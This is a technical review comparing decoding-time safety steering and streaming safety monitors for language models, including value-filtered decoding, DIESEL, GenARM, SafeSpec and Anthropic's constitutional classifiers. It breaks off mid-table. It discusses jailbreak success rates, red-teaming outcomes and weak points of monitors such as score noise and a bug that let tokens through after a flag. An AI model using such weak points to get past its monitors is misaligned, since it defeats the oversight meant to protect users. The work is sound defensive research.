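The training loss then biases the estimated probability of a safe ending downward. Unsafe replies are scarce, so the loss weights them at 0.7 and safe ones at 0.3. That weighting alone would turn a true probability of 0.86 into an estimate of about 0.72. This is consistent with the measured calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual safety rates, which was between 0.13 and 0.20 across the three datasets. Calibrating $c$ corrects the intervention rate for this bias, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer corresponds to a 50% chance of a safe ending.

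### How much safety a given rate of intervention buys

The experiments used three base models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 4 E4B) and three datasets: HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, another set of human preferences about safety. The table gives results on HH-RLHF with $K = 40$. On that dataset, 84% of the undefended model's replies were harmless.

| Target α | Replies unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Fallback used |
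|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

At the strictest target, which protects 95% of safe replies, harmlessness did not measurably improve. On BeaverTails, for example, it went from 86% to 86.5%. Large gains came only with settings that allow the filter to change a quarter to two thirds of the safe replies.

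Poor detection doesn't seem to be the main reason unsafe replies remained. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the filter changed about 17% of the HH-RLHF replies. Einbinder and colleagues found that the rate of needless interventions tracked $\alpha$ closely, so safe replies account for only about four of those 17 points. The rest must have been unsafe replies, roughly three quarters of all the unsafe ones, unless something such as rounding differences between runs also changed some text. Most of the unsafe replies therefore still ended badly even though the filter had intervened, which couldn't happen with exact values. The rewritten text must have passed the scorer's check, because the fallback was almost never used.

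The filter made some of the printed replies safer and others less safe. Asked how to open all the fire hydrants in town, the base model wrote that tampering is illegal "without permission" and then gave a step-by-step guide. The filter rejected "permission" and drew "authorization" instead, and the reply went on to advise against trying. But an unnecessary intervention can make a reply less safe, as well as harming its style. In three other examples, the base model's reply was safe and the filtered one was not. In one of these, the base model declined to explain Molotov cocktails and suggested reading about the history of the term, while the filtered reply began to describe how to make one.

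The fallback figures are probably shares of replies with at least one fallback, since their standard errors match 200 yes-or-no outcomes. Fallback was rare except at $\alpha = 0.85$ on HH-RLHF, a setting that Einbinder and colleagues advise against. The rate there was 70% with $K = 10$ and 71.5% with $K = 80$, so drawing more tokens didn't help. If passing tokens had held 5% of the probability, all ten draws would have failed 60% of the time, and all 80 only 2%. Almost nothing in the vocabulary therefore passed where fallback occurred. If the values were exact, the averaging property would rule this out after the first token.

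The judge rates a working answer to a criminal request as helpful and a refusal as unhelpful, so part of the drop in the helpfulness column comes from the filter preventing harmful answers, as intended.

### Against the other steering rules

Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with ARGS, Controlled Decoding and CARDS, using the same scorer for all four so that the comparison was between decoding rules. They ran each method at five strengths on 500 prompts and plotted safety against helpfulness and against similarity to the base model's reply. At a given level of safety, the filter's replies were the most similar to the base model's. They were also as helpful as the other methods' replies or somewhat more so, though the filter had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The difference came from prompts where the base model's reply was already safe, because the other methods made those replies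 less helpful and even somewhat less safe. When the base model's reply was unsafe, all four methods did about equally well.

The similarity result makes the filter look somewhat better than it is. The filter's decoder keeps the base model's own random draw whenever that draw passes, so a reply in which every draw passes has a similarity of exactly 1. Controlled Decoding draws 40 tokens and picks among them. Even at zero strength, it would produce a new sample from the base model, which would differ from the recorded reply without being any worse. A second independent sample from the base model would have been a useful reference point.

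Einbinder and colleagues also state that the rival methods changed every reply. This seems inconsistent with the rule they give for CARDS, which they applied to single tokens instead of its usual longer segments. At the weakest setting, for a prompt with a value of 0.9, CARDS would accept any token with a value above about 0.3, so it should have left many safe replies unchanged.

### Threshold and tilt when the scores are wrong

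An error in $\hat V$ affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, but the exponential tilt passes every error on to the probabilities. In the car example with $c = 0.5$, no candidate lies within 0.1 of the threshold, so errors of up to 0.1 don't affect the filter. The same errors could shift up to 24% of the probability under a tilt with $\lambda = 5$.

With $c = 0.25$ the comparison reverses. "To" has a value of 0.20 and "by" has 0.30, so errors of 0.1 can make the filter keep "to" and remove "by". The decoder would then choose "to" 80% of the time instead of never. The filter is more robust only if few values lie near the threshold, which is doubtful in practice. At a typical step all the candidates have nearly the same value, and when that value is close to $c$, small errors determine which tokens the filter keeps.

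Einbinder and colleagues prove a second result for a simplified error that pushes every value towards the threshold $c$, and check it on simulated vocabularies of 50 tokens. The filter kept a higher average value than the tilt in every case they tabulated. Much of that lead would exist even without errors, because the filter requires every token to reach $c$, while the tilt they compare it with only has to reach $c$ on average. With values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and $c = 0.65$, the filter would lead by about 0.18 if scores were exact. The lead was 0.17 with errors of 0.05 and 0.11 with errors of 0.2. It was smallest, at about 0.04, when most of the probability clustered just below the threshold.

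The test on real models added random noise to the scores at each step. The table shows harmlessness without noise and with the heaviest noise, whose standard deviation was twice that of the scores across a reply.

| Dataset | Base model | Filter | Filter, noisy | Controlled Decoding | Controlled Decoding, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
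| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter was ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons across five noise levels. Each rate has a standard error of about two to three points, so without noise, only the PKU-SafeRLHF gap is clearly larger than chance would explain. The consistency across noise levels gives the other gaps some support.

The settings affect this comparison more than the noise does. Einbinder and colleagues compared the two methods at settings they estimated to satisfy the same threshold, which gave Controlled Decoding a $\lambda$ of 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths in their trade-off curves. In the car example, a tilt of 0.2 lowers the chance of "to" from 0.60 to 0.58. Even with exact values, a tilt this weak can raise the chance of a safe reply by only about $\lambda p(1-p)$, or at most two to four percentage points on these datasets. The filter had targets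 of 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65, and at those settings it left only 44%, 12% and 31% of replies unchanged. Its largest advantage, on PKU-SafeRLHF, came at the target that Einbinder and colleagues don't recommend. Controlled Decoding would have been a stronger baseline with a tilt large enough to change as many replies as the filter did.

The filter lost more than the tilt when the scores became noisy. It dropped six points on PKU-SafeRLHF and three on BeaverTails, compared with zero and one and a half for Controlled Decoding. A tilt of 0.2 gives the scores little weight, so noise in them has little effect. Noise is most likely to harm a filter by making it reject tokens in replies that were already safe, and the table doesn't measure this.

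### One judge for training and testing

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled the scorer's training data, judged the final replies for safety and helpfulness, and served as one of the three base models. The scorer therefore learned to predict this model's judgments, including its mistakes, and a filter built on the scorer will tend to select text that the same model rates as safe. This bias affects the measured gain over the base model more than the ranking of the four methods, because all four used the same scorer.

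Einbinder and colleagues checked the judge on 280 examples and agreed with it on 91.4%. They had revised its instructions by hand to improve agreement with human labels, so this figure may be too high if they used some of the same examples for both. The instructions also contain blunt rules, such as marking any reply with an explicit slur as unsafe even if the reply condemns the word. The 6.5-point gain on BeaverTails is smaller than the judge's 8.6% disagreement rate, but errors that are equally likely for both methods would make a real gain look smaller rather than create a false one. An independent judge model or human raters would provide better evidence.

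HenDav, in *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, reports a test of a scorer released for the same method, using 2,178 unseen HH-RLHF prompts and again a Llama 8B judge. The share of unsafe replies fell from 46.2% to 35.9%, while a helpfulness score from a separate reward model fell from 0.532 to 0.466. This scorer predicts the chance of an *unsafe* ending, so its recommended limit of 0.3 corresponds to $c = 0.7$. With 46% of replies unsafe, the theoretical upper bound on needless changes at that limit is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing even if the scores are exact. The calibrated limit was about 0.80, or $c = 0.2$, which HenDav says "barely intervenes" and leaves the unsafe rate about the same.

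According to the same page, the hidden states a model computes while writing differ slightly from those it computes when reading the finished text in one pass, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. HenDav reports that a scorer trained on the reading states can classify replies well but still fail to steer them, so the released scorer was trained on states captured during generation.

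## The cost of scoring candidates, and steering compared with stopping in deployed systems

For each token, a steered decoder runs the base model and then scores $k$ candidates, even when the scores don't change the reply. A monitor that stops the reply if it turns harmful needs only one score per token. The extra computation is probably one reason the safeguards Anthropic has publicly described stop replies instead of steering them.

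### Counting the work for a 500-token reply

A model does about two arithmetic operations per parameter, excluding its embedding tables, to process one token. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses this approximation to compare steering methods. Its estimates are 12.9 billion operations per token for LLaMA 7B and 0.17 billion for GPT-2 Small, an older model with 124 million parameters.

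The table applies these figures to a 500-token reply from LLaMA 7B with ten candidates per token, leaving out the computation for the prompt. Without steering, generating the reply takes 500 passes through the base model, or about 6.4 trillion operations.

| Way of scoring | Added work | Total, relative to no steering |
|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model that rereads the reply for each candidate | 1,252,500 tokens through the reward model | 2,506× |
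| 7B reward model that reads only the new token | 5,000 tokens through the reward model | 11× |
| GPT-2 Small that rereads the reply for each candidate | 1,252,500 tokens through GPT-2 Small | 34× |
| GPT-2 Small that reads only the new token | 5,000 tokens through GPT-2 Small | 1.13× |
| Probe on the base model's hidden state after each candidate | 4,500 more base-model passes | 10× |
| 7B model that rates the whole vocabulary at once | 500 tokens through the second model | 2× |

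The probe does almost no arithmetic, but each of the ten candidates needs its own base-model pass to produce the hidden state. The pass for the chosen candidate also supplies the logits for the next token, so the total is ten passes, not eleven. A one-layer draft head like the one in Root Defence Strategies would reduce the total to roughly 1.4×, but the hidden states would be approximate.

A probe that only monitors the reply avoids this extra computation, because the base model already computes the hidden states of the tokens it writes. The same probe can therefore add almost no computation as a monitor, even if using it to choose tokens adds a lot.

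### A small scorer that remembers what it has read

A scorer's design determines whether it must reread the reply for each new token. In a one-directional model, the internal numbers for each token depend only on that token and earlier ones. They don't change as the reply grows, so the scorer can store them and process only the new token. Reward-Augmented Decoding (RAD) relies on this property.

Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on two million comments that people had rated for toxicity. The scorer learned to predict the rating of the whole comment from every prefix. With $r_t$ as the prediction after $t$ tokens, $\hat r$ as the correct value and $l$ as the comment's length, the loss is

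$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t-\hat r)^2}{l(l+1)/2}$$

The factor $t$ gives longer prefixes more weight. In a 20-token comment, the first prefix accounts for 0.5% of the total weight and the last for 9.5%, so failing to guess the outcome from one word adds little to the scorer's loss. During decoding, RAD multiplies each candidate's reward by a strength $\beta$ and adds the result to the candidate's logit, which applies an exponential tilt to the candidates' probabilities.

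On GPT-2 Large, RAD with 20 candidates and $\beta = 50$ cut the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 from 25.7% to 1.4%, and raised perplexity only from 11.3 to 13.1. DExperts reached 2.1% with a perplexity of 32.4. RAD needed 3.4 times as much computation as unsteered GPT-2 Large. Deng and Raffel calculated an increase of only 3% for LLaMA 65B, where the scorer was tiny compared with the language model.

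That small overhead came with weaker steering. At the same $\beta$, the toxic share on LLaMA 65B fell only from 21.5% to 10.8%. Raising $\beta$ to 500 lowered it to 1.9%, but perplexity rose from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel suspect that the scores were distorted because GPT-2 and LLaMA split text into different tokens. They recommend using a small model from the base model's own family.

The 3% figure also covers only arithmetic. Storing and copying the scorer's internal values for every candidate takes GPU memory, so the system can generate fewer tokens per second. Memory use and arithmetic both grow with $k$.

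### Rating the whole vocabulary in one pass

GenARM's reward model is a second language model, so, as with DExperts and SafeDecoding, one pass scores every token. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, define the reward of a reply as the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities under this model, $\pi_r$:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

They train $\pi_r$ on preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, so that the preferred reply gets the larger sum. At each step, the decoder combines the two models:

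$$q(v) \propto \pi(v)\,\pi_r(v)^{1/\beta}$$

Xu and colleagues prove that restricting rewards to log-probabilities doesn't limit what the model can learn. For any reward $r$, let $\pi_r(y)$ be proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. The logarithm of $\pi_r(y)$ equals $r(y)$ minus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so it ranks any two replies to the same prompt as $r$ does.

The proof concerns rewards for whole replies, but the decoder rescales its probabilities after every token. In the two-step tree, suppose $\pi_r$ gives the harmful reply zero probability and each of the two safe replies 0.5. With $\beta = 1$, the decoder starts with "Sure" 80% of the time, whereas weighting whole replies by the same $\pi_r$ would give 50%. GenARM's reward model doesn't account for the base model usually continuing "Sure" to a harmful ending, so the decoder makes the same error as the late scorer.

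GenARM still did well on ordinary preferences. On 300 HH-RLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred GenARM's reply 65% of the time and ARGS's 26% of the time. GenARM also led CARDS by 55% to 40% and DPO training by 48% to 45%. Like the win rates for Controlled Decoding, these don't separate harmlessness from helpfulness.

A 7B reward model can also steer a 70B base model. On a general test of instruction following, it gave the larger model more than 70% of the improvement that DPO training had achieved, while adding only about a tenth to the computation. Steering towards several goals takes more computation, because GenARM uses a separate reward model for each one. *UniARM* (2026) describes a later alternative, PARM, which combines the preferences in a single reward model.

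### Why timings don't follow the operation counts

Xu and colleagues timed four methods on one NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU, using a 7B base model and a 7B reward model. GenARM took 7.3 seconds to generate 128 tokens, ARGS took 7.7, CARDS took 87.1 and Transfer-Q took 130.5. Transfer-Q extends each of ten candidates by 20 tokens before scoring it, so it generates about 200 tokens for each token it keeps.

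If ARGS scored ten candidates, as in its own main test, it needed eleven model passes per token to GenARM's two, yet it took only 6% longer. A GPU can process the ten candidates together. For a single user, much of the time goes into reading the model's weights from memory, which the GPU has to do only once for the group. The version of Root Defence Strategies without a draft head probably benefited in the same way, since it kept at least half of the undefended model's speed.

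When other users' requests take up a busy server's spare arithmetic capacity, counting operations is a better guide to the computational overhead than timing a single user's request.

Software can affect speed even more than the decoding rule does. ARGS took about three times as long as CARDS in the CARDS paper by Li, Wang and colleagues, but was eleven times faster than CARDS in the GenARM tests. Hardware and settings may explain part of this reversal, but whether the software reuses the scorer's earlier work and processes candidates together could easily explain most of it. Neither comparison shows how much slower either method is than standard sampling.

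### Scoring only when it might matter

Value-filtered decoding can avoid most of the computation needed to compare candidates, because it keeps the first token that passes the filter. The base model would have to process that token anyway, so if the first draw is accepted, scoring it takes no extra forward pass. Suppose that in a 500-token reply, the first draw is accepted at 490 steps, and at each of the other ten, a draw has only a 10% chance of being accepted. With a limit of ten draws per step, each of these difficult steps takes about 6.5 draws on average. Scored one at a time, the draws for the whole reply would take about 555 forward passes, 11% more than without steering. Scoring them in batches would save time at difficult steps but waste computation at easy ones.

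Einbinder and colleagues say their method is comparable in computational efficiency to the baselines they tested. They also released a version built on vLLM, an open-source program for running language models on servers. This matters because servers normally generate replies for many users together, and a decoder that redraws tokens for some replies has to fit into that process.

Another way to save work is to check larger pieces of text. *C-SafeGen* (2026) runs a guardrail model only where a claim in the reply ends, and can then go back and resample. If a claim ended every 25 tokens, a 500-token reply would need 20 checks, plus any for resampled text. Scoring ten candidates at every token would require 5,000 scores for the same reply.

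### Checks that share work with speculative decoding

A system that already uses speculative decoding runs a small model or module beside the base model. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, by Wang and colleagues, uses the small model both to draft tokens and to steer. *Speculative Probing*, by Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2026), shows that the module can also serve as a classifier. Qwen3.5 and several other recent models come with a one-layer drafting module that stores its own internal values for the text. Zhang and colleagues append one to five learned vectors to that text, run the module on them and pass the result to a linear classifier. Each new task requires training only about 16,000 to 20,000 parameters.

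The reported overhead of each additional task is below 1%, an estimate based on counting operations rather than measuring time. The true share depends on how often the check runs. For a base model with 32 layers, running a one-layer module once takes about 3% of the computation needed to process a single token, so checking after every token would add more than 1%. Checking a long request once would add far less.

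On 500 multilingual prompts, the best of these classifiers judged 78.2% correctly, compared with 74.5% for Qwen3Guard's 8B classifier and 67.3% for Llama Guard 3. The comparison favours the new method because it had trained on 10,000 prompts from the same dataset. On a different dataset, one version still scored 79.0%, while a rival probe's score fell from 80.5% to 69.0%. All these tests classified requests, not unfinished replies. The classifier reads only tokens that the base model has already accepted, so it monitors the model but doesn't choose tokens.

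Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpec*, combine monitoring with a limited form of steering:

1. A small model drafts a segment, such as one step of reasoning.
2. The large model reads the segment and rates its quality from 0 to 9. A two-layer probe on the large model's hidden state rates its safety during the same pass.
3. If the segment is safe and good enough, the decoder keeps it. If it is safe but poor, the large model rewrites it.
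4. If the segment is unsafe, the decoder deletes it and inserts a reminder to check for harm and refuse if necessary. The small model then drafts several alternatives, and the decoder keeps the one with the highest safety score.

The SafeSpec abstract reports a 15% reduction in attack success rate and a speedup of 2.06 times on harmless work, with Qwen3-32B as the large model. Unlike standard speculative decoding, SafeSpec keeps any draft that scores well enough, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model may write much of the reply.

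### Classifiers that stop the reply

Xu and colleagues argue for SafeSpec by raising three objections to stopping a reply outright: noisy scores cause needless refusals, a stop throws away work that may have been partly correct, and repeated interruptions break up long chains of reasoning. All three matter less if the classifier rarely stops a harmless reply, and Anthropic has published figures on how rarely its classifiers do this.

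*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version of Anthropic's system, designed mainly to keep people from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the request. As the model writes its reply, a second classifier predicts at each token whether the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the prediction exceeds a threshold.

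The output classifier is a fine-tuned language model trained on copied reply labels. With $y$ as the label and $p_t$ as the prediction after $t$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} L_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t)$$

The first term keeps the classifier trained on ordinary text prediction, and the second is the usual penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. Sharma and colleagues found that replacing $p_t$ with the highest prediction so far helped. This suits their system because one high score is enough to end the reply. The same change would make the score much less useful for steering. After an early peak, every candidate that scored below the peak would get the same number, so the decoder couldn't rank them.

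In automated tests on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on real Claude.ai traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The protection also depends on how quickly the serving software stops a flagged reply. During an earlier red-teaming exercise, an implementation error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

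Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that uses less compute. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads the reply together with the request. This made the system more robust but increased its compute by about 50%. They then added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes only about 10% of it to the main one. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut the system's compute by a factor of 5.4. The newer main classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so the other changes contributed a factor of only about 1.8.

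The largest further reduction in compute came from using a linear probe for the first stage. The second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single classifier that read request and reply together. If the 23.7% overhead measured in 2025 is a fair baseline for the earlier system, the new one adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model. This estimate is rough because the guarded models and classifiers changed between the tests.

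The probe's training also suits stopping better than steering. Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over several consecutive tokens, so that one odd token doesn't trigger a flag. They also weight the loss towards the tokens that reveal the harm, so the probe can rate a prefix as harmless if it becomes harmful only with later text. This reduces false alarms in a monitor, but a decoder that chooses tokens would benefit from earlier warnings, even if they were less accurate.

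In a shadow deployment on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate could be lower. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the system, and none found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in about as much detail as an undefended model would.

The strictest setting that Einbinder and colleagues tested for value-filtered decoding allows changes to 5% of safe replies, a hundred times Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%. The two figures measure different things, because Einbinder and colleagues filter for a much broader range of harm, and a changed reply may still be useful, whereas a stopped one isn't. But a steering system could not simply adopt Anthropic's target, because calibration would need at least 1,999 safe replies to set a threshold for that rate, and the filter produced no measurable safety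 gain even at 5%.

Qwen3Guard-Stream also checks each token of a reply as the model generates it. Unlike a probe, it is a separate classifier, so it can monitor a model without access to its hidden states, but it requires an additional model pass for each token.

### Who can steer a model

Steering a model requires more access to it than monitoring its text does. Deng and Raffel point out that weighted decoding needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, while PPLM also needs gradients. GenARM and SafeDecoding need probabilities from two models. Root Defence Strategies and value-filtered decoding need hidden states, which only someone running the model can normally get.

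A company that hosts a model can therefore use any of these methods, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware. A customer who receives only text through an API can't use methods that need token probabilities, but can still use those that compare finished replies, such as best-of-$K$, by paying for several replies. If the API also returned probabilities for the top tokens, the customer could in principle request one token at a time, but a 500-token reply would then take 500 requests.

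Value-filtered decoding needs a trained scorer and a set of safe replies for calibration, as well as access to the model. Einbinder and colleagues therefore suggest that model providers release reliable safety or value classifiers.

Published evidence of use in production is stronger for monitoring than for steering. Anthropic has tested monitoring on its own traffic, and Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kramár and colleagues that put probes into use at production scale for Google's Gemini models. Cunningham and colleagues mention integrating classifier signals into sampling as future work, which suggests that the system they describe doesn't yet use its scores to choose tokens. Other providers may already use scores this way without having announced it, and users couldn't easily tell from the replies.

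## Safety gained and quality lost against standard sampling

A provider deciding whether to steer a model needs to know how much safer its replies become than under standard sampling, and how much quality they lose. DIESEL is a useful case because Ganon and colleagues measured both safety and quality and varied its settings one at a time. In their hardest test, DIESEL cut Llama 3's share of harmful replies from 93% to 22%. Some of that drop probably comes from a rule that stops the reply, and the tests provide little evidence about harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

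### What a fair comparison requires

A steered decoder and its baseline need the same decoding settings. If the steered decoder always takes the top-scoring token, it needs a greedy baseline as well as a sampled one, because its results will differ from standard sampling even if the harm scores have no effect. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses, and the probability of refusal is 60% on each of 100 requests. The model complies with about 40 requests under sampling and none under greedy decoding. If the probability of refusal is 40% instead, it complies with about 60 under sampling and all 100 under greedy decoding.

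The requests should include harmless ones, some of which look dangerous. Researchers also can't choose the harmful requests by how the undefended model answered them. If a model answers some requests harmfully half the time, and the test keeps only the cases where it did, the undefended model's rate of harmful answers is 100% by construction. Drawing a second reply, without any defense, would cut that rate to about 50%.

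The replies need room to turn harmful, and the judge should not be the scorer or the scorer's teacher. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) falls short on both points, although it does use matching settings and a low temperature of 0.1. Its defence adjusts the vectors that represent the prompt's words, rather than re-ranking tokens, until OpenAI's moderation service gives the reply a low harm score. The safety results come from the same service. Since the adjustment stops early once the highest category score falls below 0.1, a low final score partly confirms that the procedure ran as designed.

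Saglam and Kalogerias also cap replies at 128 tokens, reasoning that any harmful passage in that window is enough to trigger the service. A reply that opens with warnings and gives the instructions after that point would pass. They report that harm scores didn't rise on harmless prompts with odd framing as evidence that safe replies stay intact, but a needless refusal would also get a low harm score.

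### How DIESEL combines its scores

DIESEL scores the base model's five most probable tokens by their closeness to a list of unwanted concepts. If $e(v)$ is the sentence-embedding vector of the reply extended by candidate $v$, and $e(r)$ is the vector of concept $r$, the candidate's safety score is

$$\gamma(v) = 1 - \max_r \cos\big(e(v), e(r)\big)$$

so higher means safer here, and only the closest concept counts. The decoder then picks the candidate with the largest total

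$$S(v) = P(v) + \alpha\, d\, \gamma(v), \qquad d = \max_j \gamma(v_j) - \min_j \gamma(v_j)$$

where $P$ is the base model's probability, $\alpha$ is 15 and $d$ is the spread of safety scores among the five candidates. If even the best safety score is below 0.6, the decoder gives up and returns a stock apology.

The scores of the safest and least safe candidates differ by the spread, $d$. The formula multiplies this difference by $\alpha d$, so with $\alpha = 15$ the safest candidate gains an advantage of $15d^2$ over the least safe one. This advantage is only about 0.04 for a spread of 0.05, and 0.15 for a spread of 0.1. Above a spread of about 0.26, it exceeds 1 and outweighs any difference in probability.

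The table uses the four words from the car-theft example, with invented safety scores. The second set of scores has the same pattern as the first but three times the spread.

| Candidate | Probability | Safety score, spread 0.1 | Total | Safety score, spread 0.3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to" | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.65 | 0.58 | 3.21 |
| "by" | 0.25 | 0.72 | 1.33 | 0.64 | 3.13 |
| "not" | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1.27 | 0.82 | 3.79 |
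| "illegal" | 0.05 | 0.68 | 1.07 | 0.52 | 2.39 |

DIESEL selects "to" with the narrow spread and "not" with the wide one. "Illegal" has the lowest safety score in both cases because it is on DIESEL's list of concepts, even though it is the word most likely to lead to a safe ending.

The squared spread fixes the main fault of sorting by score alone. In the soup recipe, the safety values differed by 0.003. An equal spread in DIESEL's scores would give the safest word an advantage of about 0.0001, so the base model's preference would decide. However, each added token changes a long reply's vector less than a short one's. If the spread halves as the reply grows, the advantage falls to a quarter. Re-ranking should therefore have most of its effect near the start of a reply. The stop rule doesn't weaken this way because it depends on the level of the scores, not their spread.

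### What the safety figures compare

DIESEL lowered the attack success rate for all four kinds of jailbreak on all three chat models (Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna), by between 2 and 78 percentage points. On Llama 3 it ranked third among the defences against one attack and fourth against another, although Ganon and colleagues write that it ranked first or second in all cases. The undefended success rates for those two attacks were only 5% and 7%. In the hardest test, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 22% with DIESEL and at least 84% with every other defence, and the pattern on the other two models was similar. None of the reported tests used an attack redesigned to counter DIESEL's scorer, so the figures don't show how well it would resist one.

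The baseline in these tests sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and top-p of 0.9, while DIESEL always chose the highest-scoring token. Running the baseline with greedy decoding would have separated the effect of the harmfulness score from the effect of not sampling. On the hardest attack, the gap is probably too large for greedy decoding alone to explain, since a model that complies 93% of the time under sampling would usually comply under greedy decoding too.

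A more serious problem is that the test on models without safety training probably leaves out every prompt that got a safe reply without the defense. The test uses harmful prompts from BeaverTails, sorted into the five most common categories of harm. The categories are those of Llama Guard 3, the judge, not BeaverTails's own, and without the defense every model's rate of harmful replies is exactly 100% in every category. The researchers probably sorted the prompts by the judge's verdict on these undefended replies.

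Averaging the five categories gives these shares of unsafe replies.

| Defence | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity filter | 71% | 77% | 86% |
| One example refusal in the prompt | 44% | 19% | 51% |
| DIESEL | 41% | 32% | 47% |

The perplexity filter's results give a rough idea of how much of the fall is an artefact. The filter blocks prompts with improbable wording, and its threshold was the highest perplexity in the dataset. If that was the same dataset used in this test, the filter blocked nothing, and its results come from the same model answering the same prompts again. In that case, DIESEL reduced unsafe replies from Llama 3 by about 30 points rather than the 59 that the paper reports.

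Putting a single example of a refusal in the prompt did about as well as DIESEL on two models and better on Mistral. With the hardest jailbreak, however, attacks on models given this example still succeeded at least 84% of the time. DIESEL's advantage over the one-example prompt is therefore clearest when someone is trying to get round the model's safety training.

DIESEL's list of concepts describes nearly all of the published harm categories used by its judge, Llama Guard 3, in almost the same words. In an earlier version of the paper, Ganon and colleagues had GPT-4o judge replies against a list of prohibited activities and used the same list as DIESEL's concepts. The other defences didn't have this advantage. It is probably a smaller advantage than training on the judge's labels would have been, because a separate list of everyday words and phrases that doesn't copy the judge's descriptions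 worked better than the official categories.

The earlier version also included a small human evaluation, in which twenty raters compared pairs of replies without knowing which came from DIESEL. On average, they found DIESEL's reply safer in 80% of cases, equally safe in 10% and slightly less safe in 10%.

### How much comes from stopping the reply

With only one candidate, DIESEL has nothing to re-rank. It writes the base model's most likely token every time and acts only as a monitor, stopping if the reply comes too close to a listed concept. Ganon and colleagues varied the number of candidates from 1 to 20 and found "minimal impact" on both attack success and benchmark scores. Taken at face value, this result suggests that a monitor with greedy decoding would protect the model about as well as the full method.

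That conclusion goes a little too far, because raising $\alpha$ from 5 to 15 reduced attack success, and $\alpha$ affects output only through re-ranking. The number of candidates also affects the stop rule, which applies only when every candidate fails. A longer list makes stopping rarer, so better token choices may have offset the lost stops and kept the curve flat. It is still hard to explain why weak re-ranking at $\alpha = 5$ does worse than both full re-ranking and no re-ranking, which perform about equally well.

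Raising the stop rule's threshold improved safety, but above 0.6 the rule rejected so many replies that the benchmark scores dropped. The chosen setting is therefore close to the point where the rule starts to make ordinary answers worse.

A comparison with the earlier version points the same way. There, Ganon and colleagues used no stop rule and a fixed weight:

$$S(v) = 0.02\,P(v) + 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \max_r \cos(e(v), e(r))\big)$$

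In the earlier version, one unit of safety score counted for 24.5 units of probability (after dividing by 0.02). In the published version it counts for $15d$, or 1.5 when the spread $d$ is 0.1. The published decoder therefore gives safety far less weight when it re-ranks tokens, yet it protects better. Against one of the jailbreaks, the earlier version cut the share of replies with the worst harm rating from about 92% to 64% on Mistral and from 93% to 71% on Vicuna. The published version cut attack success from 65% to 20% on Mistral and from 90% to 40% on Vicuna. The stop rule is the most likely cause of the improvement, but this is unconfirmed because the judge, the concepts and the embedding model also changed between versions.

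The paper does not report a run with five candidates and no stop rule on the same attacks, or count how many safe replies were the stock apology. Either would settle the question. None of the six jailbreak replies it prints is the apology, so re-ranking can change the course of a reply by itself. In one, the model had begun to describe a racist website, and DIESEL turned it into a site about "unity and respect for all".

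### Quality on short answers and long ones

Ganon and colleagues report nearly equal accuracy with and without DIESEL on three benchmarks.

| Model | MMLU | SQuAD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48% → 48% | 94% → 94% | 50% → 50% |
| Mistral | 48% → 46% | 94% → 94% | 36% → 36% |
| Vicuna | 24% → 24% | 58% → 56% | 24% → 22% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages of text. The researchers used 50 prompts from each, so one answer counts for two percentage points. The TruthfulQA figures are all even numbers, which suggests another sample of 50. If so, DIESEL lost three correct answers out of 450 in total. That is good evidence against a large loss on this kind of question, although Vicuna's MMLU score was already at the level of guessing among four options and could hardly fall.

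However, these benchmarks are a poor test of steering. A multiple-choice answer needs one letter, and a SQuAD answer is often a few words copied from the passage, so the decoder chooses few tokens and the reply has little chance to drift towards a listed concept.

Just-Eval, with its longer replies, shows a loss.

| Model | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
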